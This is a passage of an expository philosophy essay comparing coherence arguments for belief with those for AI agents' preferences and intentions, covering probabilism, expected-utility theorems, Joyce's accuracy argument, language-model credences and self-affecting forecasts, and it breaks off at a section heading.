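# Coherence arguments for the goals, preferences and intentions of AI agents, compared with those for belief

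## Beliefs, desires, intentions and what it means for them to be coherent

A coherence argument is meant to show that an agent's attitudes must fit together in a certain way, without first settling whether any of them is correct. The best-known coherence arguments concern belief. Since the 1920s, philosophers and mathematicians have used them to defend probabilism, the view that degrees of belief ought to obey the axioms of probability. AI safety researchers have used the same style of argument to claim that a sufficiently capable AI system will act as if it maximises expected utility, whatever its goals. It is much less clear that this style of argument works for what an agent wants and plans than for what it believes.

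Suppose a courier robot carries blood samples around a hospital. It has three attitudes that are coherent together: a credence (a degree of belief, from 0 to 1) of 0.6 that the lift is working, a preference for the lift over the ramp, and an intention to reach the laboratory by noon.

Each of the robot's attitudes could be incoherent. Its beliefs are incoherent if it has a credence of 0.6 that the lift is working and 0.41 that it is not, because exactly one of these must be true and the credences add up to 1.01. Its preferences are incoherent if it prefers the lift to the ramp, the ramp to the tunnel and the tunnel to the lift, because whichever route it picks, it likes another better. Its intentions are incoherent if it intends to reach the laboratory by noon and believes that it must set off now to get there, but does not intend to set off now.

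Kiesewetter and Worsnip's *Structural Rationality* (2023), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes all three patterns among its plausible examples of incoherence. Coherence in this sense is an absence of conflict, and they point out that it usually does not require the attitudes to support one another. The three faults look alike, but credences, preferences and intentions have different functions, so an argument that works for one may depend on something the others lack.

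### What the attitudes are

Philosophers call beliefs and desires propositional attitudes: states directed at a proposition, such as the proposition that the lift is working. A credence is the graded form of a belief. A desire is a state of wanting something to be so. A preference is comparative, and ranks one option above another or level with it. (Whether a robot really has any of these is a separate question. Suppose for now that it does.)

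The robot might want to recharge more than it wants anything else and still not intend to. The philosopher Michael Bratman, whose theory takes up much of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), calls intentions "conduct-controlling pro-attitudes". An agent tends to keep its intentions without reconsidering them, and reasons from them to the steps they require. So although it is ordinary for the robot to want to be at both the laboratory and the charging dock at noon, it would be incoherent for it to intend both. Metapsychology's review of Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* draws this contrast from his theory. The term "practical attitude" covers all the states that guide action, including desires, preferences, goals, intentions and plans.

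Philosophers usually distinguish belief from desire and intention by "direction of fit". Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, recall Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective has written "butter" but the basket contains margarine, he fixes the mistake by correcting his notes. If butter is on the shopper's list, he has to change what is in the basket, because crossing out "butter" would not fix his mistake. A belief is like the detective's notes, and a desire or an intention is like the shopping list.

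The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes the same distinction as one between the truth conditions of beliefs and the satisfaction conditions of desires. A belief is true if the world is as the agent believes it to be, and false otherwise. A desire is satisfied if the world comes to be as the agent wants.

For coherence arguments, the important difference between beliefs and desires is that a belief is at fault when it doesn't match the world, while a desire isn't at fault for that reason alone. If the robot believes that the lift works when it is broken, the belief is false and the robot ought to drop it. If the robot wants the samples in the laboratory and they are still in the basement, the mismatch gives it a reason to act. A desire may still be objectionable on other grounds, such as being cruel or pointless.

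The same representation can function as a belief or a desire. *Direction of Fit*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, describes a robot that shakes hands. A single parameter sets how far the robot revises its initial expectation about the handshake on contact. When the parameter is low, the robot keeps its expectation and pushes the other person's hand to where it expected the hand to be, so the grip is forceful. When the parameter is high, the robot revises its expectation completely and the handshake goes limp. So we can't tell whether a state is a belief or a desire from its content alone; we have to look at what the system does when the content doesn't match the world.

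Direction of fit is a metaphor, and Sobel and Copp oppose attempts to define belief and desire by it. Mismatch with the world cannot alone distinguish a false prediction from a disappointed wish, because in both cases the world did not turn out as represented. The comparison between belief and action needs only a claim weaker than a definition, that falsity is a defect in a belief but a desire is not defective merely because it is unsatisfied.

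### The axioms for credences

To state the probability axioms, start with a finite set of propositions that includes a necessary truth and a necessary falsehood, and that also includes the negation of any proposition in it and the "and" and "or" of any two. Write C(X) for the agent's credence in X. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), the credences are probabilistic if every one of them lies between 0 and 1 and they meet two conditions:

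- Normality: C(X) = 1 if X is a tautology, and C(X) = 0 if X is a contradiction.
- Finite additivity: C(X or Y) = C(X) + C(Y) whenever X and Y cannot both be true.

"The lift is working" and "the lift is not working" cannot both be true, so additivity requires the robot's credences in them to sum to its credence in "the lift is working or it is not". That last sentence is a tautology, so normality requires the robot's credence in it to be 1. The robot's credences of 0.6 and 0.41 sum to 1.01, which violates the axioms.

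It also follows that if X entails Y, the credence in X may not exceed the credence in Y. For example, the robot may not be more confident that the lift is working and empty than that it is working. By additivity, its credence in "working" is the sum of its credences in "working and empty" and "working and occupied", and neither of those can be negative.

### The axioms for preferences

The counterpart for preferences comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 gave axioms for preferences over lotteries. A lottery in their sense is any option that yields various outcomes with known probabilities, and a sure thing is a lottery with one outcome. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a critique of the idea that AI alignment is a matter of satisfying preferences, give the four axioms in words. Somewhat more exactly, for any lotteries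 L, M and N:

- Completeness: the agent ranks L at least as high as M, or M at least as high as L, or both (in which case it is indifferent).
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks L at least as high as M, and M at least as high as N, it ranks L at least as high as N.
- Continuity: if the agent ranks L above M and M above N, there is some gamble between L and N that it ranks exactly level with M.
- Independence: the agent's ranking of L and M does not change when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery N.

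By their theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a way of assigning numbers (utilities) to outcomes such that the agent always ranks the lottery with the higher expected utility higher. The expected utility of a lottery is the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability, all added up:

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Suppose the robot prefers arriving early to arriving on time, and on time to late, and is indifferent between arriving on time for certain and a gamble with a 0.8 chance of early and a 0.2 chance of late. If we set the utility of late to 0 and early to 1, on time must have utility 0.8, the gamble's expected utility. The robot can take the lift, which gives it a 0.6 chance of early and a 0.4 chance of late, or the ramp, which gives it a 0.7 chance of on time and a 0.3 chance of late. The lift has an expected utility of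 0.6 and the ramp 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the robot prefers the lift if it obeys the axioms.

The robot must take the lift because independence allows it to replace "on time" in the ramp lottery with the gamble it ranks equal to "on time". The ramp then gives a 0.56 chance of early and a 0.44 chance of late, which is worse than the lift's 0.6 chance of early and 0.4 chance of late. A robot that took the ramp anyway, with its other preferences unchanged, would violate at least one axiom. The zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary. With utilities of 20, 100 and 120 instead of 0, 0.8 and 1, the lift's expected utility is 80 and the ramp's is 76, so the ranking is the same.

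According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities to be objective chances. Later theorems, including Leonard Savage's, allow subjective probabilities, so the 0.6 could instead be the robot's own credence about the lift.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem identifies the preferences that expected utility can represent. It does not show that anyone ought to have such preferences, or that anyone will.

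The representation also does not describe what goes on inside the agent. The robot might choose its routes from a lookup table and contain no number that corresponds to a utility. According to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Decision Theory*, expected utility theory is a way to assess the results of decision procedures, and rational agents "merely act as if" they maximise expected utility.

So an argument that AI systems must be expected utility maximisers needs a further premise, and its conclusion depends almost entirely on that premise. The premise could be normative (rationality requires the four axioms) or predictive (training, competition or self-modification will produce systems that satisfy them). Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that the alignment literature often treats results like this one as "coherence theorems" about rational agency, and that some writers assume the axioms while others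 argue for them. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation theorems and the foundations of decision theory*, deny that such theorems can justify the rule that we should maximise expected utility.

The predictive premise may fail even if rationality does require the axioms, because obeying them might take too much computation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can tractably compute choices that comply with the axioms, so it has to approximate. A system that came close to maximising expected utility could still raise most of the worries people have about maximisers. But the result does mean that a more capable system is not more coherent by definition, and someone who thinks capability and coherence go together has to explain why.

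### Coherent and wrong

Suppose the robot makes its credences coherent by changing them to 0.6 and 0.4, even though its camera clearly shows a sign on the lift door that reads OUT OF ORDER. Its new credences are still unreasonable. The robot would also be coherent if it wanted above all to smash the samples, ranked its routes by how many vials each was likely to break, and intended to take the bumpiest.

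Kiesewetter and Worsnip distinguish structural rationality, which is coherence among one's attitudes, from substantive rationality, which is responding correctly to one's reasons, including the evidence. Two technicians who disagree about whether the lift works can agree that the robot's credences of 0.6 and 0.41 are incoherent without knowing what its sensors have detected, and they would reach the same verdict if the proposition were about the weather. Standard decision theory concerns structural rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes it as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable.

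Some philosophers think incoherence is just a sign that at least one of the attitudes is unreasonable. On their view, an incoherent set is faulty because one's reasons could never support every attitude in it. The standard reply is a case in which each attitude is reasonable alone. Suppose the robot's evidence permits a credence of either 0.6 or 0.61 that the lift works, and so a credence of either 0.4 or 0.39 that it does not. A robot with credences of 0.61 and 0.4 then has two individually permissible credences that are impermissible together, because they sum to more than 1. Some philosophers reject the case by denying that evidence is ever this permissive. If the case stands, though, coherence is a separate requirement and needs its own argument.

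An agent could also meet such a requirement in several ways. The robot that intends to arrive by noon but doesn't intend to leave now could leave now, give up on noon, or reconsider whether it has to leave now. Kiesewetter and Worsnip call this kind of requirement wide-scope. On the rival, narrow-scope reading, an agent that intends an end and believes some means is necessary for it must intend the means, and can't comply by dropping the end. On the wide-scope reading, a proof that AI systems must be coherent would rule out certain combinations of goals, beliefs and plans, but would not show which goals to expect.

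### Two ways to argue for coherence

One strategy is to score the attitude against an outside standard. For belief the standard is truth, and the score measures accuracy. In the simplest case, beliefs have no degrees. A true belief earns R points and a false one loses W, where W is greater than R because error is worse than ignorance. Suppose the robot believes both that the lift is on the ground floor and that it is on the third floor. If one of the beliefs is true, the total is R − W; if neither is, the total is −2W. Both totals are below zero, so whatever the facts are, the robot does worse than if it had no opinion on either question, which would score zero. The argument for probabilism has the same structure and doesn't require anyone to bet or act. It uses a theorem that for any credences that break the axioms, some particular alternative is more accurate whatever the facts are.

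The other strategy, exploitation, shows the defect through the agent's choices, which together leave it worse off by its own standards. A Dutch book exploits incoherent credences with a set of bets that each look fair to the agent but together are certain to lose it money. A money pump exploits cyclic preferences with a series of trades in which the agent pays to end up where it began. The agent's own preferences determine what counts as a loss, so exploitation needs no outside standard and extends to preferences without much adjustment. But it does need assumptions about how attitudes lead to choices. Critics also doubt that it identifies what is fundamentally wrong with the agent. A loss that only a bookmaker with full knowledge of the agent's mind could inflict, and that will almost certainly never happen, may be a symptom of the defect rather than the defect itself.

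The accuracy strategy looks deeper, but it extends to practical attitudes only if something can play the part for them that truth plays for belief. Truth suits that part because the state of the lift settles whether the robot's belief is true, whatever the robot thinks; a credence can be nearer to the truth or further from it; and a belief that misses the truth is defective for that reason. Satisfaction is the obvious substitute, and some philosophers do hold that attitudes are incoherent when they cannot all succeed, where a belief succeeds by being true and an intention by being satisfied. But an unsatisfied desire need not be defective, and an agent scored on satisfaction could get full marks by wanting only what was already the case. Goodness is an older candidate, and Plato, Aristotle and Kant all held, in one form or another, that desire aims at the good as belief aims at the true.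 Goodness would suit the part if there is a fact about how good it is for the samples to arrive that does not depend on what the robot or anyone else wants. Many people who are happy to call beliefs true or false would not accept that there is such a fact.

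## A language model trained for truthfulness and the accuracy argument

Truth may not be a standard even for what an AI system believes. A large language model is first trained to predict how a text continues, and a good prediction can be a false statement, as when the text is a flat-earther's blog post. In *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues argue that a model trained only for prediction has no beliefs and that no norm of coherence applies to it. They also argue that further training for truthfulness can give it beliefs, and that the accuracy argument for probabilism then applies to it as it does to us.

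### Arational and irrational systems

Before we can call a language model's contradictory answers a fault, we need to know whether norms of rationality apply to it. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because he violates norms that apply to him, whereas a toaster is arational because the norms don't apply to it, so it can't violate them.

Hofweber and colleagues reject as too simple a quick argument that language models have beliefs. The argument is that models know that Paris is the capital of France, and to know something is to believe it. The objection is that a thing can carry information without knowing anything. We can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but the snow doesn't know about the wildlife. Hofweber and colleagues are willing to grant that a model's internal states represent the world, but they doubt that these states have the standard of correctness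 that belief requires. If you falsely imagine that you are head chef at a French restaurant, you have made no mistake, but you would have if you believed it.

Developers train a pretrained model only to assign probabilities to the next token, which is roughly the next word. Its internal states function properly if they help with that. The model might form an internal picture of the world because this makes text easier to predict, but the picture could be simple, useful and wrong. Suppose text about hospitals is easiest to predict by assuming that the lifts always work. A state that represents the lifts as always working would then be false but not defective by the standard of prediction, so it isn't a belief.

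Most models that people use have had more training than this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's answers, and developers adjust the model to earn higher ratings. If the raters reward truthfulness, the process selects internal states partly for their contribution to true answers, and truth becomes part of what those states are for. A camera that connects the model to its surroundings could have the same effect, as could training text that developers chose because it was true. (Text that merely happened to be true would not be enough, because a standard concerns what a state is supposed to do.)

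Text from the internet contradicts itself, so a model that captures it faithfully should contain contradictions too. People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, so contradictory beliefs can't all fit it. This gives people a reason to keep their beliefs coherent, and a model whose states aim at truth has the same reason.

### Reading credences off answers

Probabilism is about credences in propositions, while a language model's probabilities are for tokens. Hofweber and colleagues connect the two through the question "Is it the case that p?" Let as(p) be the total probability the model gives to replies that assent, such as "yes", "sure" or "I couldn't agree more", and ds(p) the total for replies that dissent. The model's credence in p is then

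cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose p is the claim that the lift is working. Asked about p, the model gives probability 0.63 to assent, 0.27 to dissent and 0.10 to evasions, such as a reply that it can't discuss the matter. Excluding the evasions, its credence in p is 0.63/0.90 = 0.7. Asked about not-p, it might give 0.45 each to assent and dissent, so its credence in not-p would be 0.5. The two credences would then sum to 1.2, which is incoherent. The definition is meant to allow this, because if it made every model coherent, no model could violate a norm of coherence.

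The definition leaves out hedged replies like "I am quite sure that p", because whether a model's hedges match its credences is a further question. But hedges and credences are hard to keep separate. In a companion study, *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) point out that a model can express 80% confidence in two ways. It can give an answer a probability of 0.8, or give a probability of 1 to the answer followed by "I am 80% sure of it". Nobody knows which reflects the model's own uncertainty. The assent-based definition also fails for a model that lies, as its proponents concede, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein has objected to this account of credence. The formula also assigns numbers to pretrained models, which the definition's proponents think have no beliefs. So it can measure the strength of a belief only if there is independent reason to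 think the model has one.

### Joyce's argument

Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, wanted a defence of probabilism that did not rely on betting losses but showed what is wrong with incoherent credences as a picture of the world. He begins from the difference between a guess and an estimate. If you guess that a batter will get two hits and he gets three, you are simply wrong, as wrong as if he had got ten. If you estimate two, it matters how close you were. A credence, for Joyce, is an estimate of a truth value, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. In the form that Hofweber and colleagues apply to language models, the argument runs:

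1. Credences ought to be accurate, meaning close to 1 in truths and close to 0 in falsehoods.
2. The Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between credences and truth values, measures how inaccurate they are.
3. For any credences that break the probability axioms, some particular coherent credences have a lower Brier score however the world turns out. No coherent credences are dominated in this way.
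4. It is irrational to hold credences that are dominated by others that are not themselves dominated.

So credences ought to obey the axioms.

The model with credences of 0.7 in p and 0.5 in not-p scores 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 if p is true and 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 if p is false. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would score 0.32 and 0.72, so they are more accurate either way (assuming that a change of credence doesn't affect whether the lift works). This does not make 0.6 the right credence, since 0.3 and 0.7 would score only 0.18 if p is false.

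### The geometry

We can see where 0.6 and 0.4 came from by plotting the model's credences as a point in a square, with its credence in p along the bottom and its credence in not-p up the side. The perfectly accurate corner is (1, 0) if p is true and (0, 1) if p is false. Coherent credences sum to 1, so they lie on the diagonal between those corners. The Brier score is the squared distance from the model's point to the perfectly accurate corner.

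The point (0.7, 0.5) is off the diagonal, and the nearest point on the diagonal is (0.6, 0.4). The squared distance between them is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The shortest path meets the diagonal at a right angle, so by Pythagoras's theorem, moving along it reduces the squared distance to each corner by exactly 0.02. The improvement is therefore the same whether or not the lift works.

With more propositions the picture has more dimensions, but the reasoning is the same. Each way the world could be is a point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. Joyce credits the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti with showing that the coherent credence functions are exactly the weighted averages of these points. They form a solid with no dents, so a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. An incoherent credence function c is a point outside the solid. Let c* be the point in the solid nearest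 to c. At c*, the angle between the directions to c and to any possible world must be at least a right angle. Otherwise a small step from c* towards that world would stay in the solid and come closer to c, so c* would not be the nearest point. Because the angle is at least a right angle, c* is closer than c to every possible world.

A similar picture shows why no point dominates a coherent one. Suppose some point d were closer to every possible world than a coherent point c is. Put a flat wall halfway between c and d, at right angles to the line joining them. Every possible world would be on d's side of the wall, and so would every weighted average of those worlds. But c is one of those averages because it is coherent, and it lies on the other side of the wall, so no such d can exist.

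### Why squared gaps?

De Finetti imagined a miser who pays a fine based on the score of the numbers she reports. He could choose any fine, since a miser wants to minimise all of them. Joyce saw that he couldn't do the same, because nobody has reason to minimise an arbitrary penalty on their beliefs. He therefore set out constraints that any reasonable measure of inaccuracy should meet, and argued that every measure meeting them gives the same result. He has since conceded that not all of these constraints were well justified.

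Suppose we add up the plain gaps instead of their squares. Credences of 0.7 in p and 0.5 in not-p then score 0.8 if p is true and 1.2 if it is false, and so do credences of 0.6 and 0.4. No pair of credences in p and not-p can dominate another by this measure, because each pair's two scores always add up to 2. In *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, Maher uses this measure against Joyce, and argues that two of Joyce's constraints are implausible and that the vindication fails without them.

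A good reply to Maher's example is that the plain-gap score favours jumping from a credence of 0.6 to certainty with no new evidence. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in p, and 0.4 in not-p, expects a credence of y in p to have a plain gap of 0.6(1 − y) + 0.4y = 0.6 − 0.2y, which is smallest when y is 1. With squared gaps, the expected penalty is smallest when y is 0.6. A score is "strictly proper" if anyone with coherent credences expects them to score better than any alternative. The Brier score, unlike the plain-gap score, is strictly proper, and mathematicians have proved the domination result for every continuous strictly proper score.

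Pruss, in *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, asks how this would look to someone who thinks that some incoherent credences are rational. Suppose this non-probabilist accepts credences of 0.7 in p and 0.5 in not-p. Pruss gives her a way to make decisions with them. She starts with the worst payoff, then adds each possible improvement multiplied by her credence that the payoff will be at least that good. A bet that pays $10 if p is worth $7 to her, and a bet that pays $10 if not-p is worth $5. But the two together pay $10 whatever happens, so she values the package at $10, and a bookmaker can't sell it to her for $12.

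Under the Brier score, her credences have an expected penalty of 0.46 by her own method of valuing outcomes, while 0.6 and 0.4 have an expected penalty of 0.44. The score therefore gives her a reason to abandon credences she considers rational, without any new evidence. The objection to the plain-gap score was that it does this to someone with coherent credences, and she can ask why the same objection doesn't apply when the credences are hers. Strict propriety prevents the problem only for coherent credences, and the dispute was about whether those are the only ones that deserve this protection.

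Pruss describes several ways a non-probabilist can respond. The non-probabilist can reject one of the conditions that produce the domination result. Continuity, for instance, fails if knowledge has special value and requires a credence above some threshold, because accuracy would then jump at the threshold. She can also accept all the conditions, extend them to her own credences, and conclude that no score satisfies them, so scores are the wrong tool for judging credences like hers. Or she can deny that every coherent credence function is rational. Some philosophers think it is irrational to give zero credence to anything possible, and it isn't odd for an irrational credence function to assign another a higher expected accuracy than its own. Pruss shows that if strict propriety fails for even one coherent function, the domination result can fail too.

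He concludes that accuracy arguments are only weak evidence for probabilism, which seems a little harsh. On the decision method he describes, the non-probabilist must deny that moving one credence closer to the truth, with the rest unchanged, always improves accuracy. That denial is hard to accept for simple credences about a lift, although Pruss does question the principle. Still, the argument won't persuade anyone who began with a worked-out alternative to probabilism, and the claim that "credences aim at truth" doesn't produce the result without a further choice of score.

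### What human feedback rewards

Hofweber and colleagues raise a worry about their own favourite case: raters can't reward truth directly, only what they believe to be true. They compare this to the old problem of whether perception connects us to the world or only to how it appears, but don't take the comparison further. Given the geometry of the accuracy argument, the worry seems to threaten more than the use of the word "belief".

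The domination result depends on the fact that p and not-p can't both be true, but raters can approve both. One rater may reward a confident yes to p and another a confident yes to not-p, or the same rater may reward both on different days. If the target is approval, then (1, 1) is a possible outcome alongside (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the weighted averages of the three fill a triangle that contains (0.7, 0.5). The coherent alternative is then no longer better in every case, since at (1, 1) its penalty is 0.52 and the penalty for the incoherent credences is 0.34. So the argument works only if the target is truth itself or the verdicts of consistent raters. Careful experts judging settled questions might be nearly consistent.

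There is a second problem even if the raters are infallible. Suppose they give one point for a true answer and none for a false one, and the model says yes to p with probability a. On average it earns a if p is true and 1 − a if p is false, which in both cases is 1 minus the plain gap between a and the truth value. If we treat the model's probability of saying yes as its credence, this reward amounts to the plain-gap score, by which 0.7 and 0.5 are no worse than 0.6 and 0.4. It also pushes a model that says yes 60% of the time towards saying yes every time. Hase and colleagues note that RLHF has made answer probabilities less well calibrated on some benchmarks, meaning that they track less closely how often the answers are right. One would expect this from such a reward, though real RLHF is more complicated.

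Training a model to give true answers is therefore different from training it to have accurate credences, which developers could do by applying the Brier score to its probability of "yes". Hofweber and colleagues could also say that the model's states aim at accuracy, as measured by a strictly proper score, whatever the details of the reward. But then the training wouldn't explain why that kind of score is the right one.

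### From a training target to a norm

A thermometer that shows two temperatures at once is defective, but nobody would call it irrational, so having a function may not be enough to subject a state to a norm of rationality. Joyce lists several explanations of why truth is the standard for full beliefs. It may be an obligation on anyone who has beliefs, or part of what believing is, so that an attitude is a belief only if its holder is committed to counting it successful when true, or it may be grounded in our practices of evaluating one another. Joyce says it doesn't matter which explanation is right. That holds for people, because each explanation implies that our beliefs should be true, but the explanations could have different implications for a language model. Being selected for true answers seems different from being committed to truth, and Hofweber and colleagues admit that they have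 not said exactly what it takes for truth to become the standard for a state.

Raters also reward answers for being helpful, concise or elegant. A model with dominated credences might earn more reward overall than a coherent one, if users prefer affirmative answers. So we can conclude only that incoherence is a defect in a model's states insofar as accuracy is their standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* makes a similar point about people. Even someone who doubts that accuracy is the source of a credence's value can accept that if it is, probabilism follows.

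### A model trained on inconsistent data

Whether a norm applies to a model and whether the model meets it are separate questions, and the second is hard to test. A chatbot may contradict itself because it fails at coherence or because it has correctly learned contradictory text. Hofweber and colleagues propose to distinguish these causes by training a model from scratch on text whose inconsistency the experimenters control.

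Hase and colleagues built such a corpus from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It has 204 million tokens and covers 100,000 facts about an invented world. Some properties make others likely, so where someone studied helps predict their occupation. The corpus includes ten plain statements about each fact. At least six give the most probable answer, and the rest may contradict it. Other sentences call a statement true or false, or use "and", "or" and "not". They trained an 83-million-parameter model on this text and compared it with a Bayesian model that computed the probabilities the same text supports.

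The language model memorised over 90% of the facts, but its probabilities were not coherent. The probabilities it gave to a statement and its negation should have summed to 1, but the sum was off by 0.22 on average, about the same error as giving 0.7 to one and 0.5 to the other. The model did learn that its probabilities for "true" and "false" after the same sentence should sum to 1. Its errors on "and" and "or" averaged 0.34 and 0.21, but these are weaker evidence of incoherence, because the tests assumed that the two statements were independent, which the probability axioms don't require.

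The team then edited individual facts with a small amount of further training. The model always learned the new fact but did not adjust the answers that depended on it. Some new facts, such as a different university, should have changed the most likely answer to another question, such as the person's occupation. In these cases, the model agreed with the Bayesian answer 97% of the time before the edit and 1% afterwards.

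Hofweber and colleagues, previewing this work, say that the model's probabilities track the incoherence of the training data, and that this largely favours the view that rational norms are effective. The published results don't support that reading. A pure text predictor should also track the inconsistencies in its training text. In this corpus, the plain true-or-false sentences are noisy, while the sentences with "not" are always labelled correctly. A statement might be labelled true six times in ten and its negation labelled false every time. A model that copied both proportions perfectly would have credences of 0.6 and 0, so at least part of the measured incoherence could come from learning the text accurately.

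Hase and colleagues did not train the model for truthfulness, so on Hofweber and colleagues' account it is arational and its incoherence violates no norm. The model is also tiny, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that it lacks the basic logical abilities of larger models. The experiment shows that learning facts from text need not produce coherent probabilities. To test whether training for truthfulness makes a model more coherent, researchers would have to train one of two otherwise identical models for truthfulness and compare the coherence of the two.

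### Intentions and desires

Hofweber and colleagues confine their case to belief. They agree that desires and intentions can also be irrational, and that an intention can be irrational given what the agent believes and wants, but they leave these cases for later work and expect similar issues to arise. At least one issue will be different, because the geometry needs a set of possible targets and they don't say what the targets would be for a desire, such as the desire that the samples reach the laboratory.

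## A forecaster whose forecasts change the outcome

The accuracy argument compares two sets of credences in each possible world, holding that world fixed. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 are certain to be more accurate than 0.7 and 0.5 only if changing them doesn't change whether the lift works. That condition can fail when the agent, or anyone else, acts on the agent's credences.

### A belief that makes itself false

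Suppose that every evening a technician reads the courier robot's credence in p, the proposition that the lift will be working the next day. If the credence is below 0.5, he services the lift overnight and it works. Otherwise he doesn't service it, and it breaks down. So p is true exactly when the robot's credence in p is below 0.5, and the robot knows this.

A coherent robot with credence x in p has credence 1 − x in not-p. If x is below 0.5, p is true and the Brier score is 2(1 − x)², which is more than 0.5. If x is 0.5 or higher, p is false and the score is 2x², which is at least 0.5. A coherent robot therefore gets its best possible score, 0.5, by having credence 0.5 in both p and not-p. If it then raises its credence in not-p to 1 and leaves its credence in p at 0.5, it becomes incoherent but more accurate. The lift still breaks, because the technician looks only at the credence in p,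 and the score falls to 0.25.

Joyce's theorem still holds. The nearest coherent pair to 0.5 and 1 is 0.25 and 0.75, and it has a lower score whether p is true or false. The trouble is that the robot can't adopt the new pair and leave the world as it was:

| Credences in p and not-p | Score if p is true | Score if p is false | Score if the robot adopts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
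| 0.5 and 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 1.125 | 0.125 | 1.125 |

The philosopher Michael Caie has used such cases to argue that incoherent credences are sometimes rational. Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, discusses a close variant and doubts that it settles anything, because every option is unattractive. Incoherent credences seem irrational, and coherent ones are unstable. Once the robot notices that its credence in p is 0.5, it can infer that the lift will break, and then 0.5 is too high.

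### A bribe for Emily

Hilary Greaves describes a case in which the most accurate credences are coherent but still look absurd. Konek and Levinstein present it this way in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*. Emily is walking in a garden, and a child is playing in plain view in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten has a chance of 1 − 0.5x of coming out to play.

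If Emily believes her eyes, x is 1 and each of the ten has a chance of 0.5 of coming out. Her best credence about each is then 0.5, which is off by 0.5 whatever the child does, so her total Brier score is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she can get herself to be certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten are sure to come out. She can be certain of that too, and her only error is about the child in front of her, for a total of 1. For a credence of y in the first child, with credences about the others that match their chances, the expected score is

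(1 − y)² + 10 × 0.5y × (1 − 0.5y) = 1 + 3y − 1.5y²

which is lowest when y is 0. The bribe starts to pay when there are five children in the summerhouse. Some other measures of accuracy would not reward it with these numbers, but Konek and Levinstein note that for any measure one can construct a case in which taking the bribe is best.

Emily ignores her evidence when she takes the bribe, but she breaks no axiom of probability. So the view that rational credences are the ones that would make the believer most accurate conflicts with probabilism and also with the more basic idea that you should believe what you can plainly see.

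### Judging a belief by its fit

Konek and Levinstein reply that we can evaluate both the act of adopting credences and the state of having them. An act is good to the extent that it makes the world satisfy the agent's desires, so if Emily wants only accuracy, her best act is to adopt a credence of 0. A state of belief is good to the extent that it fits the world, and it is no better for having made the world fit it. They base this on direction of fit, the difference between the detective's notes and the shopping list. They argue that we can judge whether Emily is epistemically rational only by evaluating her state of belief.

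They compare two strategies for buying your partner a birthday present. You could find out what she wants and buy that, or you could buy socks and slip her a pill that makes her want socks. The pill more reliably makes her desire match the present, but it does so in the wrong way, and so does Emily's bribe.

Their test is that an agent is epistemically irrational if, given its evidence, it ought to prefer some other set of credences to its own. Suppose Emily has taken the bribe. Her evidence shows that a child is in front of her and that the other ten are about to come out, so the credences that best fit the world are 1 for all eleven children. She ought to prefer those to her own, so she is irrational. If she adopted them, each of the ten children would have only a 0.5 chance of coming out and her expected score would be 5, but this makes no difference to the test. If Emily instead believes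 what she sees, she passes, since her credences match the chances exactly.

This approach has a problem. The bribed Emily is certain that there is no child in front of her, so she is perfectly accurate when judged by her own credences. Konek and Levinstein therefore add a principle that an agent who knows the chances must use them, rather than its own credences, to estimate accuracy. They admit that the principle isn't fully general, since one could bribe Emily to have false beliefs about the chances. It also means that ruling out the bribe depends largely on her evidence.

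The robot with credences of 0.5 in p and 1 in not-p fails the test too. It knows the lift will break, so it ought to prefer credences of 0 and 1. But every other pair also fails, coherent or not. If the robot's credence in p is below 0.5, the lift will work, so it ought to prefer a credence of 1. If its credence is 0.5 or above, the lift will break, so it ought to prefer 0. Konek and Levinstein accept this result in a similar case, where an insecure boss promotes an employee only if she doubts that he will. They say the fault lies with the world, not with their account, and that the same thing happens with preferences. A machine that read your mind could make whichever button you preferred pay less than the other.

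So their reply protects only part of probabilism. Incoherent credences are still always defective, but all the credences available to an agent may be defective. Their view also requires Emily to accept an expected score of 2.5 when she knows how to get 1.

### Two kinds of dominance

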